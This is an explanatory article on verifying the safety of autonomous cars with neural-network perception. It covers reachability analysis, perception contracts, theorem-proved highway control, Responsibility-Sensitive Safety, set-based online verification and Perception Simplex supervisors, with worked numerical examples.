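The sets tend to grow. If the car doesn't brake, the distance in the example lies between 9.8 and 11.2 m after one second, so the range has widened from 1 m to 1.4 m. It widens more than necessary if the verifier stores separate ranges for distance and speed, because these ignore the fact that the faster cars are also the nearer ones. Interval propagation inside a network ignores connections between values in the same way. More precise tools store each state as a polynomial function of the starting state plus a small error interval, which preserves most of the connection.

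The planner's decisions cause a different problem. After 0.3 s the distance lies between 16.94 and 18.06 m, so a planner that brakes once the distance falls to 17 m would brake in some of these cases but not in others. The verifier has to follow both branches, and the number of branches can double with each such split.

### A small racing car in a corridor

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, tested how far this approach could go with a network that reads raw sensor data. The network took distances from the car's lidar and output a steering angle. The one-tenth-scale car ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The property to verify was that the car never comes within 0.3 m of a wall during a 7 s run through a corridor with one right-angled turn.

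Verifying the whole loop requires a formula for what the sensor measures in each state. In a corridor with straight walls, this is simple geometry, because the car's position and heading determine the length of each lidar ray. But near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls depending on the car's exact position, and the verifier must check both cases. The difficulty therefore grows exponentially with the number of rays.

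The researchers trained twelve networks that used 21 rays and proved the property for seven of them. For the other five, the verifier crashed or ran out of time. They split the 20 cm range of starting positions into narrow strips and verified each separately. With 41 rays, each 2 mm strip took more than three hours on average, and two of the 100 strips didn't finish within a day. With 61 rays, the verifier failed. A full scan from this lidar has 1,081 rays. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the computing time, and the car's motion and the lidar geometry took up the rest.

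They then drove the twelve 21-ray networks through a real corridor of the same dimensions, ten runs each. With most reflective surfaces covered, the car avoided the walls in 109 of 120 runs. Without the covers it avoided them in only 76, because reflected rays made it seem that there was no wall where they pointed. One of the networks with a proof crashed in all ten runs in the uncovered corridor.

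Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour where the environment resembles the model, but their counts support this less strongly than their wording suggests. In the covered corridor, the seven networks with a proof succeeded in 64 of 70 runs (91%), and the five without a proof succeeded in 45 of 50 (90%). A missing proof may only mean that the verifier's bounds were too loose to prove the network safe.

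### Which distance errors still let the car stop?

No one has a formula for what a camera will record on a street, so a perception contract, which limits the error of the estimate, stands in for the camera and the detector. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state. They also need an invariant set R, a set of safe states that the car never leaves once it is inside. The contract has to meet two conditions:

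- Conformance: in every state in R and every environment considered, the real network's estimate lies in M.
- Correctness: from every state in R, whichever estimate in M the controller receives, the next state is in R too.

For the pedestrian scene, R consists of the states in which the car can still stop if it starts to react now. Stopping from speed v takes 0.5v + v²/10 metres, which is 15 m at 10 m/s. The next image arrives 0.1 s later, so the planner has to brake no later than the first image taken at a distance below 0.6v + v²/10, which is 16 m at the same speed. If it brakes at an estimated 17 m, the estimate may be at most 1 m too long. The limit was 2 m in the first section because the calculation there left out the metre that the car travels between images.

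The tolerable error depends strongly on speed. The table gives it for a planner that always brakes at an estimated 17 m.

| Speed | Must react by | Largest permitted overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5.5 m | 11.5 m |
| 8 m/s | 11.2 m | 5.8 m |
| 10 m/s | 16 m | 1 m |
| 11 m/s | 18.7 m | none |

At 11 m/s, no contract satisfies the correctness condition, because this planner would brake too late even with a perfect detector. At 10 m/s, the limit applies only when the pedestrian is between 15 and 16 m away. Overestimating the distance by 20 m when she is 60 m away does no harm, so a single limit of 1 m for all distances would reject detectors that are good enough. Underestimates never cause a collision in this scene, but they make the car brake unnecessarily, so a complete contract would limit them too.

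Correctness is a matter of calculation, while engineers have to estimate conformance from measured distances.

Mitra and colleagues report that researchers have used contracts to verify lane keeping for simulated cars and agricultural robots, and the automated landing of aircraft. Miao and colleagues describe one of the lane-keeping studies, in which the contract consists of linear pieces fitted to recorded estimates. The researchers proved the contract's correctness by program analysis but only tested its conformance. Some of these methods search for a contract that always satisfies correctness and fits as much of the data as possible. Such a contract can exclude some recorded estimates, and the proof does not cover those cases.

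Engineers can also use contracts to find the conditions in which a system is safe. They start with a wide range of conditions and check whether a contract for all of them satisfies both requirements. If it doesn't, they remove some conditions and try again. In the landing study, this procedure found ranges of ambient light and sun angle in which the aircraft could land safely. In the pedestrian scene, suppose fog makes the estimates up to 4 m too long. The contract then fails at 10 m/s but holds at 8 m/s, so the operational design domain (the conditions in which the car is meant to operate) could include fog with a lower speed limit.

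### Using a contract while driving

A contract lists the estimates that are possible for a given true distance. On the road, the car has only the estimate, so Miao and colleagues reverse the contract to find the true distances that could have produced it. If estimates of 22 m have occurred at true distances from 17 to 24 m, the controller acts on the most dangerous of these, 17 m.

They tested this on cruise control in the CARLA simulator, where one car follows another along a lane. A YOLO detector found the car ahead, a second network found the lane, and a depth camera measured distances. The researchers collected about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated states from three hours of driving in varied weather. They trained a Bayesian neural network on these pairs. Its weights are partly random, so repeated runs on the same estimate give a range of possible true states.

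The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. All were safe when the controllers received the true state. With the networks' estimates, the car left its lane or hit the car ahead in 45 scenarios, all of them in fog and rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe (73%) and increased the time to finish by 2.8% on average.

Their theorem guarantees safety if the true state always lies in the inferred range. In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state sometimes fell outside it. On separate test data, the range contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. Hard braking meets this requirement in a scene with one car ahead, but not if a lorry is following closely behind.

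### Error tables

A contract treats every permitted estimate as equally possible, so it can't express that a detector usually works. The alternative is to describe the detector by its error rates, which researchers measure by running it on labelled images and recording how often it reports each type of object correctly or as something else. Mitra and colleagues explain how to use these frequencies as the probabilities in a model that also contains the controller and the car's motion. A *probabilistic model checker* then calculates the probability that the modelled system ever reaches an unsafe state.

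One study applied this to a car and a pedestrian in a town. It used a separate error table for each range of distances. It also divided the data by features that the detector doesn't report but that may affect its performance or the car's behaviour.

For example, suppose that in the pedestrian scene the detector misses her in 10% of images when she is 15 to 20 m away, and the planner brakes as soon as it receives one detection in that range. The car fails to stop only if the detector misses her in all five images taken in that range. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000.

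This figure depends heavily on the measured rate. If the 10% came from 20 misses in 200 images, the true rate could be as high as 15%, which would make the failure more than seven times as likely. A similar study of an aircraft taxiing along a centre line therefore calculated a range for the result.

A more serious weakness is that the model lets the estimate depend only on the current state. It treats errors on the five images as independent, but the images show the same woman in the same coat half a second apart. The error table would show the same 10% miss rate if the detector never recognised one pedestrian in ten, but the car would then fail to stop in 10% of encounters, which is 10,000 times the calculated risk.

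A method without probabilities avoids this problem. It assumes that the network could output anything and calculates which sequences of outputs would keep the system safe. In the pedestrian scene, the car stays safe as long as the detector doesn't miss her five times in a row. Engineers can use this as a requirement when they test the detector, or check the outputs against it during operation. Checking during operation suits the taxiing aircraft, which always has a centre line to look for, but a car can't tell five misses in a row from an empty street.

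### Image generators

Researchers can also train a network to generate the images instead of leaving them out. The generator takes a few numbers, such as the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and some random values for variation, and outputs a picture of the taxiway, which goes straight into the perception network. Together, the two networks form one network that turns a true position into an estimated one. Because this combined network has only a few inputs, a verifier can bound its output over a range of positions. Reachability analysis can then use these bounds at every step.

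Several groups have verified the whole loop for taxiing aircraft, according to Mitra and colleagues. The verification competition's problem that uses generated pictures of a vehicle covers the distance estimate but not the car's response. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) avoids image generators, mainly because verifying models at the pixel level inside a closed loop is still hard to scale.

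### Margins that depend on where the car is

Geng and colleagues also study the small racing car, but their method does not model its lidar. Like a perception contract, it bounds the error of the position estimate, and it calculates the bound by applying conformal prediction to errors in recorded runs. Its new idea is to use different bounds in different parts of the corridor, because the estimates are accurate in the straight stretches and worse near the corner. A single bound large enough for the corner would make every reachable set too wide.

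The method divides the corridor into rectangular regions. In each region, a run's score is its largest estimation error there, and the region's bound is a high percentile of these scores. The method also divides the permitted 5% chance that an error exceeds its bound among the regions, as other methods divide it among time steps. A search program chooses the region boundaries and the shares of the 5%, giving more weight to errors early in the run because these have the most time to grow. Reachability analysis then allows the estimate to be wrong by up to the local bound.

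In the perception part, a convolutional network takes 21 lidar distances and estimates the car's position and heading relative to a planned path. A filter that tracks 2,000 possible positions then smooths the estimate. The verifier uses only the error bounds, not the internal structure of the perception part. The steering follows a fixed rule, turning fully left or fully right depending on the sign of the estimated error.

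The researchers split 4,000 runs of 5 s each into 1,000 for choosing the regions, 1,000 for setting the bounds and 2,000 for testing. The table compares the nine-region version of their method with bounds that vary only with time, calculated by the method of Cleaveland and colleagues. For the time-based bounds, it shows the version that kept the car farthest from the wall.

| | Nine regions | Time-based bounds |
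|---|---|---|
| Proved distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.99 cm |
| Total area of the reachable sets | 2.456 m² | 2.479 m² |
| Test runs within the bounds (target 95%) | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| Computing time | 212.5 h | 198 h |

The improvement is about a centimetre. In a simpler test, where a simulated car must climb out of a valley using blurred camera images, the reachable sets were 21% smaller, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

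Most of the verification time for the racing car was spent on the branches created by the steering rule. The researchers limited the number of branches by merging those whose sets lay close together into one larger set. With at most 50 branches per step, verification took 74 hours and the proved distance from the wall was 19.92 cm. With at most 25, it took 49 hours, but the proved distance fell to 8.99 cm.

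Unlike the 2019 proof, the guarantee is probabilistic. The car may leave the computed sets in one of every 20 five-second runs, or 36 times an hour.

### A proof with no time limit

Reachability analysis covers a fixed number of steps, and the corridor proofs end after 5 or 7 s. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a highway never collides, however long the trip. They contrast their proof with the closed-loop tools that developers compare in the annual ARCH competition, whose test problems also include car control.

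KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems in which a program controls continuous motion. Its formulas have the form [α]φ, which means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. Here α is a loop that can repeat any number of times. In each round, the other car takes any acceleration it is capable of, the controller sets the acceleration of its own car, and both cars move. To prove safety, it is enough to find a condition that implies φ, holds at the start and is preserved by each round, because it then holds after any number of rounds.

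The condition is that if both cars braked now, they would stop without touching. The proof assumes the worst about both: the front car may brake with its full force B, while the car behind can rely only on a weaker force b. If the car behind travels at speed v, the one in front at w, and the controller runs at least every T seconds, then the gap needed to choose an acceleration a of 0 or more is

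gap > v²/(2b) − w²/(2B) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT).

The last term covers the distance the car travels and the speed it gains before its next decision. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, b is 5 m/s², B is 8 m/s² and T is 1 s. The car may accelerate at 5 m/s² if the gap is larger than 98.75 m, and may hold its speed if the gap is larger than 63.75 m. At smaller gaps it has to brake. The gap must be larger than 33.75 m at the start, because with a smaller one even immediate braking might not prevent a crash.

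So far the proof shows that any controller that follows the rule is safe. To connect it to a network, Prebet and colleagues used a tool that derives from the proof an arithmetic condition on a controller's inputs and outputs. Their network received the cars' positions and speeds and scored three actions: brake, keep speed or accelerate. If the highest-scoring action satisfies the condition in every state that the proof allows, the safety theorem applies to the network. The condition contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers can't handle, so they used their own, which can.

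In 3.6 hours, the verifier found 14,917 regions of inputs for which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations from these regions produced 538 crashes when the car in front drove normally, and braking would have avoided all of them. They produced 3,593 crashes when the car in front braked hard. The network had seemed faultless in its training simulator, where cars in front rarely brake hard.

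The researchers trained a second, smaller network with frequent emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in these regions produced thousands of crashes. The test runs show only that crashes are rare from the starting points tested. For the first network, the researchers added a check that replaced any action that broke the condition. In runs where the car in front braked hard, this reduced crashes from 996 in 1,000 to none.

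The simulator differed from the proof's model in two ways. By default, its "brake" action lowered the car's target speed by one step, so a car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would get a new target of 15 m/s and speed up. The proof assumes that braking slows the car, so the researchers had to change this setting. The simulator also used coarse time steps, which caused 221 crashes in which the car hit the one in front even though it braked as the proof requires. These crashes disappeared with finer time steps.

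The proof covers a single lane and one other car, and the network receives exact positions and speeds. A perception contract could add a bounded sensing error. If the estimated gap is never more than 2 m too long, the required gap grows by 2 m. If the speed of the car in front may be overestimated by 1 m/s, the required gap grows by about another 4 m, because that car's stopping distance is 3.8 m longer at 31 m/s than at 30 m/s. Extra distance doesn't help if the detector misses the car in front.

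### Which assumptions could a road violate?

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes an assumption as the condition under which a theorem about a model also applies to the real system, and requires it to be falsifiable. For example, "no pedestrian moves faster than 2 m/s" would qualify because a single runner could disprove it, but "pedestrians behave reasonably" would not.

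Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checks, published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Of the labels they gave to the assumptions, 54% concerned the mathematical model of the system and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Assumptions specific to neural networks were also rare. Papers that don't mention sensing usually rely on it being accurate. Li and colleagues cite a proof that allows at most k missing measurements in every window of m as an example of a well-stated assumption. The limit on missed images in the pedestrian scene has the same form.

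The following table applies their question to the results in this section.

| Result | What the proof takes for granted | What could violate it on a road |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 2019 | Each lidar ray measures the distance to the nearest wall | A glass front, a polished van, anything that isn't a wall |
| Lane-keeping and landing contracts | New estimates stay within limits fitted to recorded ones | Worn markings, or light outside the recorded range |
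| Error tables | Misses occur at the recorded rate and depend only on the current state | A coat that the detector misses in every image |
| Regional error bounds | New runs resemble the recorded ones, the controller is unchanged and the tyres don't slip | A wet corner, or a software update to the steering |
| Highway proof | Exact positions and speeds, one lane, a guaranteed minimum braking force | Ice, a missed car, a car changing lanes |
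| Run-time correction | The true state is always in the inferred range, and caution never adds danger | Fog thicker than in the data, a lorry close behind |

Li and colleagues also found that many safety guarantees hold only from certain starting states, and they ask researchers to say so. The highway proof does state its starting condition, but traffic can violate it at any moment. If another car moves into the lane 10 m ahead while both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the gap is less than a third of the 33.75 m that the proof requires at the start. The theorem then does not apply until the car behind has dropped back far enough, even if its controller works correctly.

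## Can a verified supervisor keep a car with unverified networks from colliding?

Prebet and colleagues made their first network safe in the hard-braking tests by adding a check on its actions, without repairing the network. Engineers call such a check a *supervisor*.

A *Simplex architecture* combines a complex, unverified driving system with a simple checker and a simple fallback manoeuvre, usually braking. Many times a second, the driving system proposes an action. The car carries it out if it passes the check and otherwise carries out the fallback. Control engineers have to prove that the fallback avoids a collision from every state that the checker lets the car enter. The proof doesn't depend on how the driving system works, so it applies equally to a network with 300 units and to one with 34 billion parameters.

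### A safe distance between two cars

The best-known condition for such a checker is *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. Suppose one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up for a whole reaction time and then brakes only weakly. To avoid a collision, the rear car needs a gap of at least

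d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or 0 if this is negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed and ρ the rear car's reaction time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the reaction time and then brakes by at least b, and the front car brakes by at most B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s. The rear car accelerates at a = 2 m/s² during its reaction time of ρ = 0.5 s, then brakes at b = 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at B = 8 m/s². During the reaction time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 21²/(2 × 4) = 55.1 m to stop, while the front car needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

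This formula can be rearranged into the gap rule from the highway proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used the same theorem prover, KeYmaera X, to prove that RSS prevents collisions for movement along the lane. It also translated the model into Python to find where a driving simulator departs from the model. According to Manas and colleagues, another group verified a safe-distance rule in Isabelle/HOL, a different proof assistant.

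When the gap falls below d, RSS prescribes a *proper response*. During the reaction time, the rear car must not accelerate by more than a. After that, it must brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and a stopped car may not set off while the gap is too small. The proof is by induction. A collision can't happen while the gap is safe. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped, and the same argument then applies again.

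The checker applies the rule to each nearby car separately and uses the lowest of the resulting acceleration limits, so 20 cars need 20 short calculations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this works only because they chose the rules carefully. If a car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

### Not causing a crash

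Nobody can guarantee that a moving car will never be in a crash. On a multi-lane road, it can be surrounded by other cars and unable to avoid one that swerves into it. RSS instead guarantees that the car won't *cause* a crash. It formalises the duty of care in tort law, which obliges people to take reasonable care not to harm others. The safe distance covers only the first of its five rules, which is not to hit anyone from behind. The others are not to cut in recklessly, not to insist on the right of way, to take care where visibility is limited, and to avoid a crash whenever this is possible without causing another. If all road users followed the rules and stayed within the assumed limits, there would be no crashes.

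The guarantee depends on the chosen values of ρ, a, b and B. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 m less than the formula assumes. A car that follows at exactly 40.4 m and brakes at 4 m/s² then hits it at 6.3 m/s. If the rear car brakes at 5 m/s², it stops in time. Assuming weak brakes for the rear car therefore gives some protection against the front car braking harder than assumed.

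The safest assumption is that the front car can stop instantly, as it might if it hit a lorry, but the required gap would then grow to 65.4 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane could carry about 1,020 cars an hour at 20 m/s, compared with 1,590 at the original distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that regulators should set the values, because the values determine how much caution other road users must accept.

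Even moderate values lead to a lot of braking in dense traffic. If another driver merges 10 m ahead at the same speed, the gap is a quarter of the safe distance. The car behind then has to brake at 4 m/s² for about 1.3 s, slowing to 14.7 m/s, before the gap counts as safe again. A human driver might ease off the accelerator instead. The car didn't cause the dangerous situation, but its braking slows the traffic behind it.

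### Every lawful movement

RSS needs a separate rule for each kind of encounter. *Set-based online verification* instead calculates where every other road user could be at each moment and checks that the car stays clear of those places. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrates the method in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) argues for checking each planned trajectory during the drive because nobody could verify all possible traffic situations beforehand.

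The calculation uses a simplified model, which treats an oncoming car as a point that can accelerate by up to 8 m/s² in any direction. After t seconds, the car must be within 4t² metres of where it would have been at constant velocity, which is 16 m after two seconds. This circle is quick to calculate, but it includes some places a real car couldn't reach, because cars can't slide sideways. The method is still sound because the circle includes everywhere the car could reach.

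The verifier then uses traffic law to shrink the set. If the oncoming car isn't allowed to cross the centre line, the verifier removes the part of the circle in our car's lane. Without this step, it would reject almost every plan on a two-way street.

The verifier checks the next short piece of the planned trajectory together with a fallback manoeuvre that starts where the piece ends and brings the car to a safe stop. If neither overlaps any road user's set at any time, the car drives that piece and stores the fallback. Otherwise, the planner tries another trajectory. If it can't find one that passes, the car carries out the fallback it stored in the previous step. The car therefore always has a verified way to stop, provided that it started with one, the sensors are right and other road users obey the law.

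*The accident preventers* (2020), an announcement by the Technical University of Munich, describes the best-known test. The software looked three to six seconds ahead. The researchers ran it in simulated traffic built from recordings of their own test drives in Munich. Althoff, who led the work, reported that the software prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make it drive worse. The announcement omits the number of scenarios and how often the fallback was used, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

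Computation time had been the main obstacle to such forecasts, and the simplified models cut much of that time. TUM says the software evaluates sensor data every millisecond. Lidars typically complete a scan only about every 100 ms, so the software can't be getting a full new scan each time, but the figure suggests that the check is fast enough for a moving car.

Later systems apply the same check to other kinds of planner. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each part of the planner that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fallback trajectory that is collision-free under worst-case assumptions. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the method to supervise a large language model that makes driving decisions. Its fallbacks end in an *invariably safe state*, one that stays safe indefinitely, such as following another car at a safe distance.

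### What worst-case caution costs

In the pedestrian scene, a learned predictor might predict that the pedestrian will probably wait. A set-based verifier needs a limit on her speed and accounts for every path she could take within it. She stands 1.5 m from the car's path, so with an assumed limit of 2 m/s, she could be in it after 0.75 s.

The car doesn't have to brake as soon as this is possible. At 10 m/s it can still stop for her until she is 16 m away, so when she is 20 m away the verifier lets it drive another 4 m. If she has turned away from the road by then, and the law or the model rules out her turning back at once, the car never brakes. If she is still standing at the kerb, the fallback starts.

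To pass her without stopping, the car must go slowly enough that it can always either stop before it reaches her or get its front past her before she can reach its path. As in the previous section, a car at speed v can no longer stop in time once it is within 0.6v + v²/10 metres of her. Its front takes another 0.6 + v/10 seconds to cover that distance. The table shows the highest speed at which this is less than the time she needs to reach the path, ignoring the car's length.

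| Fastest she could move | She stands 1.5 m from the path | She stands 3 m from the path |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m/s (walking) | 4.7 m/s | 15.4 m/s |
| 2 m/s (walking fast) | 1.5 m/s | 9 m/s |
| 3 m/s (jogging) | Car must stop | 4 m/s |

A car that has to slow to the 2 m/s limit, which is walking pace, loses about 3 s per pedestrian if it brakes at 5 m/s² and speeds up again at 2 m/s². With 20 such pedestrians on a kilometre of street, the journey takes about 160 s instead of 100 s. If the car also has to allow for someone hidden behind a van parked 1 m from its path, it can't pass the van at any speed, because that person could step into its path within half a second.

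Nearly all of this braking is needless. In the earlier example of 1,000 pedestrians at a kerb, the verifier would have slowed the car for all of them, although 960 waited. The 95% conformal margin would not have slowed it for any of them, including the 40 who stepped out.

Engineers can combine the two kinds of prediction. *SanDRA* uses the most likely paths of other vehicles to choose manoeuvres that respect the traffic rules, and the worst-case sets for the safety check. A planner that accounts for the check in advance can also avoid a sudden stop. If the car has to pass the pedestrian at 4.7 m/s and the planner starts slowing it 50 m away, it can brake at a gentle 0.9 m/s².

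The fallback manoeuvre also affects how cautious the car must be. If the car has to stop gently, the verifier must look further ahead, and the area that other road users could reach in that time is larger. From 10 m/s, a stop at 2 m/s² takes 5.5 s including the reaction time, during which a pedestrian walking at up to 2 m/s can move up to 11 m. At 5 m/s² the stop takes 2.5 s, and she can move only 5 m. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) used 4 m/s² as a compromise in its tests, because gentler stops would make the car too cautious for its passengers and for other drivers.

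### Can the supervisor see the obstacle?

A supervisor that takes its list of road users from the same network as the driving software will miss whatever that network misses, so it can't avoid those obstacles. RSS and set-based verification both start from a list of road users.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the supervisor its own way of finding obstacles, which uses lidar and no neural network. This is possible because the supervisor needs much less information than the system driving the car. It needs the distance to an obstacle's nearest point and the strip of road the obstacle blocks, but not the type of obstacle, because the car has to avoid the combined area of all obstacles, whatever they are.

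The Depth Clustering algorithm uses geometry to tell obstacles from the ground. A lidar has a vertical column of lasers, each pointing slightly higher than the one below. The algorithm takes the points hit by two neighbouring lasers and calculates how steeply the line between them rises. The angle is 0° on flat ground and 90° on an upright surface. If the angle changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point as an obstacle.

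Bansal and colleagues prove that the algorithm can't miss an upright obstacle on flat ground if at least two lasers hit it. The line from the last ground point to the first point on the obstacle rises at some angle between 0° and 90°, and the line from there to the second point rises at 90°. The two changes in angle add up to 90°, so at least one is 45° or more, far above the 10° threshold. If only one laser hits the obstacle, the algorithm detects it only if the laser hits high enough for the first change to exceed 10°. The paper extends the result to sloping surfaces, obstacles that start above the ground, hills and measurement noise.

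These results show how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to find it at a given distance. With the 64-laser lidar in Waymo's public dataset, a height of half a metre is enough anywhere within the sensor's 75 m range. At 75 m, the obstacle must also be at least 17 cm wide to guarantee that a laser hits it. The algorithm needs at least one point on the ground in front of the obstacle. This lidar's lasers first reach the ground 6.7 m from the car, so extra sensors lower on the car would have to cover the closer area.

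The distance at which the algorithm is guaranteed to find an obstacle determines how fast the car may drive:

v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL,

where a is now the car's braking, L the delay before it brakes and D the distance available for stopping. In their simulation, the lidar had 32 lasers, the obstacle was the 0.75 m high rear of a car, a was 7.5 m/s² and L was 0.01 s. The result was 17.71 m/s, or about 64 km/h, which corresponds to a guaranteed stopping distance of 21 m. For the car in the running example, which needs half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s², the same distance would allow only 12.2 m/s.

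While the car drives, the supervisor compares the obstacles detected by the algorithm with those detected by the network. If the algorithm detects an obstacle that the network doesn't, and the car might hit it before it could stop, the car brakes. Otherwise the network stays in control.

### How well Perception Simplex worked

Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of 93,030 labelled road users outside the blind area near the car, 7,565 posed a collision risk. A detection counted only if it overstated the distance by no more than 10 cm plus 5% of that distance and covered at least 75% of the obstacle. At 16 m, the permitted overstatement is 0.9 m, just within the 1 m error that the braking planner in the previous section could tolerate.

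The algorithm met this standard for 7,402 of the 7,565. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels, and in the remaining ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into two boxes. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't support a claim about rare failures, because the researchers were judging their own system and the same road users appear repeatedly in successive images of a few scenes.

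They also ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle in the car's path, at starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and distances from 10 to 100 m. In a third of the runs, they deleted the vehicle from the network's output. Below 17.71 m/s, the supervisor then did exactly as well as a car that braked from the first moment. At higher speeds it had more collisions than that ideal car, as the formula predicts.

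The supervisor's lidar algorithm took 7 ms on average and 38 ms at worst, and comparing the lists and deciding whether to brake added at most 10 ms. The supervisor therefore took about 48 ms at worst, while the network's lidar processing took 69 ms on average and up to 129 ms. The speed calculation assumed only 10 ms for the supervisor, but using 50 ms lowers the maximum speed only slightly, to 17.4 m/s.

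The proof has several gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. It covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground but not the later steps that group the points and filter out noise, and a mistake in those steps could delete a real obstacle. The guarantee applies only to obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. Because the supervisor doesn't identify what kind of object an obstacle is, it has to use one limit on acceleration for everything from a child to a motorcycle.

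Fog is a more basic problem. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated lidar's 100 m range would shrink to 10 m in haze, which lowers the speed limit to 12.1 m/s. In dense fog it would shrink to 1 m, less than the 3.9 m to the nearest point where this lidar detects the ground, so no guarantee holds at any speed. The car needs another way to recognise fog, and then has to stop driving in it or use another sensor.

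The supervisor also brakes only for obstacles that are missing from the network's list. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The supervisor brakes if the network doesn't detect the deer. If the network detects it, the supervisor leaves the decision to the main system, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving or braking might cause a worse crash. The supervisor would probably not have saved the woman in Tempe, because Uber's software tracked her until the crash but mispredicted her path. A set-based check that made no assumption about her class would have braked for her, because it doesn't use the predicted path.

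### Are two detectors independent?

A second detector can make missed pedestrians much rarer if its misses are independent of the network's. In that case, if the network and the lidar algorithm each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, both miss only one in 100 million. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that, with independent sensing systems, validating perception against a target of one fatal error in 10⁹ hours would take only about 10⁵ hours of recorded driving.

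But misses often have a common cause. If one in 100 of the network's misses happens in fog so thick that the lidar can't detect the pedestrian either, both systems miss at least one pedestrian in a million, 100 times as many as the multiplication suggests. Two detectors that read the same lidar also share its faults. In the Perception Simplex simulations, the network processed lidar data too, and the researchers created the network's failures artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how often the two would fail together.

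A verified supervisor is still useful even though its perception can fail, but this limits what engineers can claim. Its perception can be simpler and better understood than the driving networks', and engineers can state the conditions under which it fails. They still have to measure statistically how often both systems fail at once, because the proof can't establish that.

### Supervisors in commercial cars

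Waymo calls the validation layer in its cars a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads the company's onboard software, told Axios that such caution is needed because even the best AI models still hallucinate, and a car can't undo a mistake and try again. But the layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, so it isn't the simple, provable checker of the Simplex design.

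It is also unclear how independently the layer detects people and other obstacles. According to Waymo's 2025 description, the model that generates the car's trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals to locate people, it could miss the same pedestrian as the model. Waymo doesn't report how often the layer intervenes or how often it is wrong.

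Nvidia's pairing of its Alpamayo model with conventional modules looks closer to the classical design. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the safety side, part of a system called Halos, as independent safety checks. Turing Post, drawing on an interview with Nvidia executive Ali Kani, adds that it provides explicit limits. Neither source specifies which conditions the checks enforce or whether anyone has proved that the fallback works. Like Waymo's description, both describe an architecture without giving evidence of a guarantee.

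### False alarms and dangerous stops

A supervisor that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one in every 10,000 is a false alarm, the car brakes unnecessarily 3.6 times an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would filter out the brief ones, but it would delay braking by 0.2 s, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 2 m. It also wouldn't prevent braking for a cloud of exhaust fumes that the lidar detects as solid for several seconds. Uber's system delayed hard braking by one second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 20 m.

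Bansal and colleagues found that false alarms from their lidar algorithm had little effect on the car's speed, but showed this in only one scenario, which started at 1 m/s. On a motorway, a false alarm can cause a crash. If a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there, a driver 20 m behind at the same speed who reacts after 1.5 s and brakes just as hard will hit the car at a relative speed of 12 m/s. If the car in front brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the driver behind can stop in time by braking at 8 m/s².

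Under RSS the driver behind is responsible because 20 m was too short a gap, but this doesn't help the people in the cars. Gentler braking protects the car behind, but stopping from 20 m/s then takes 50 m instead of 25 m, so the supervisor has to detect real obstacles from further away. A supervisor could also check what is behind before choosing how hard to brake. It would then need a rear view as reliable as the front one, and the proof would have to cover both directions.

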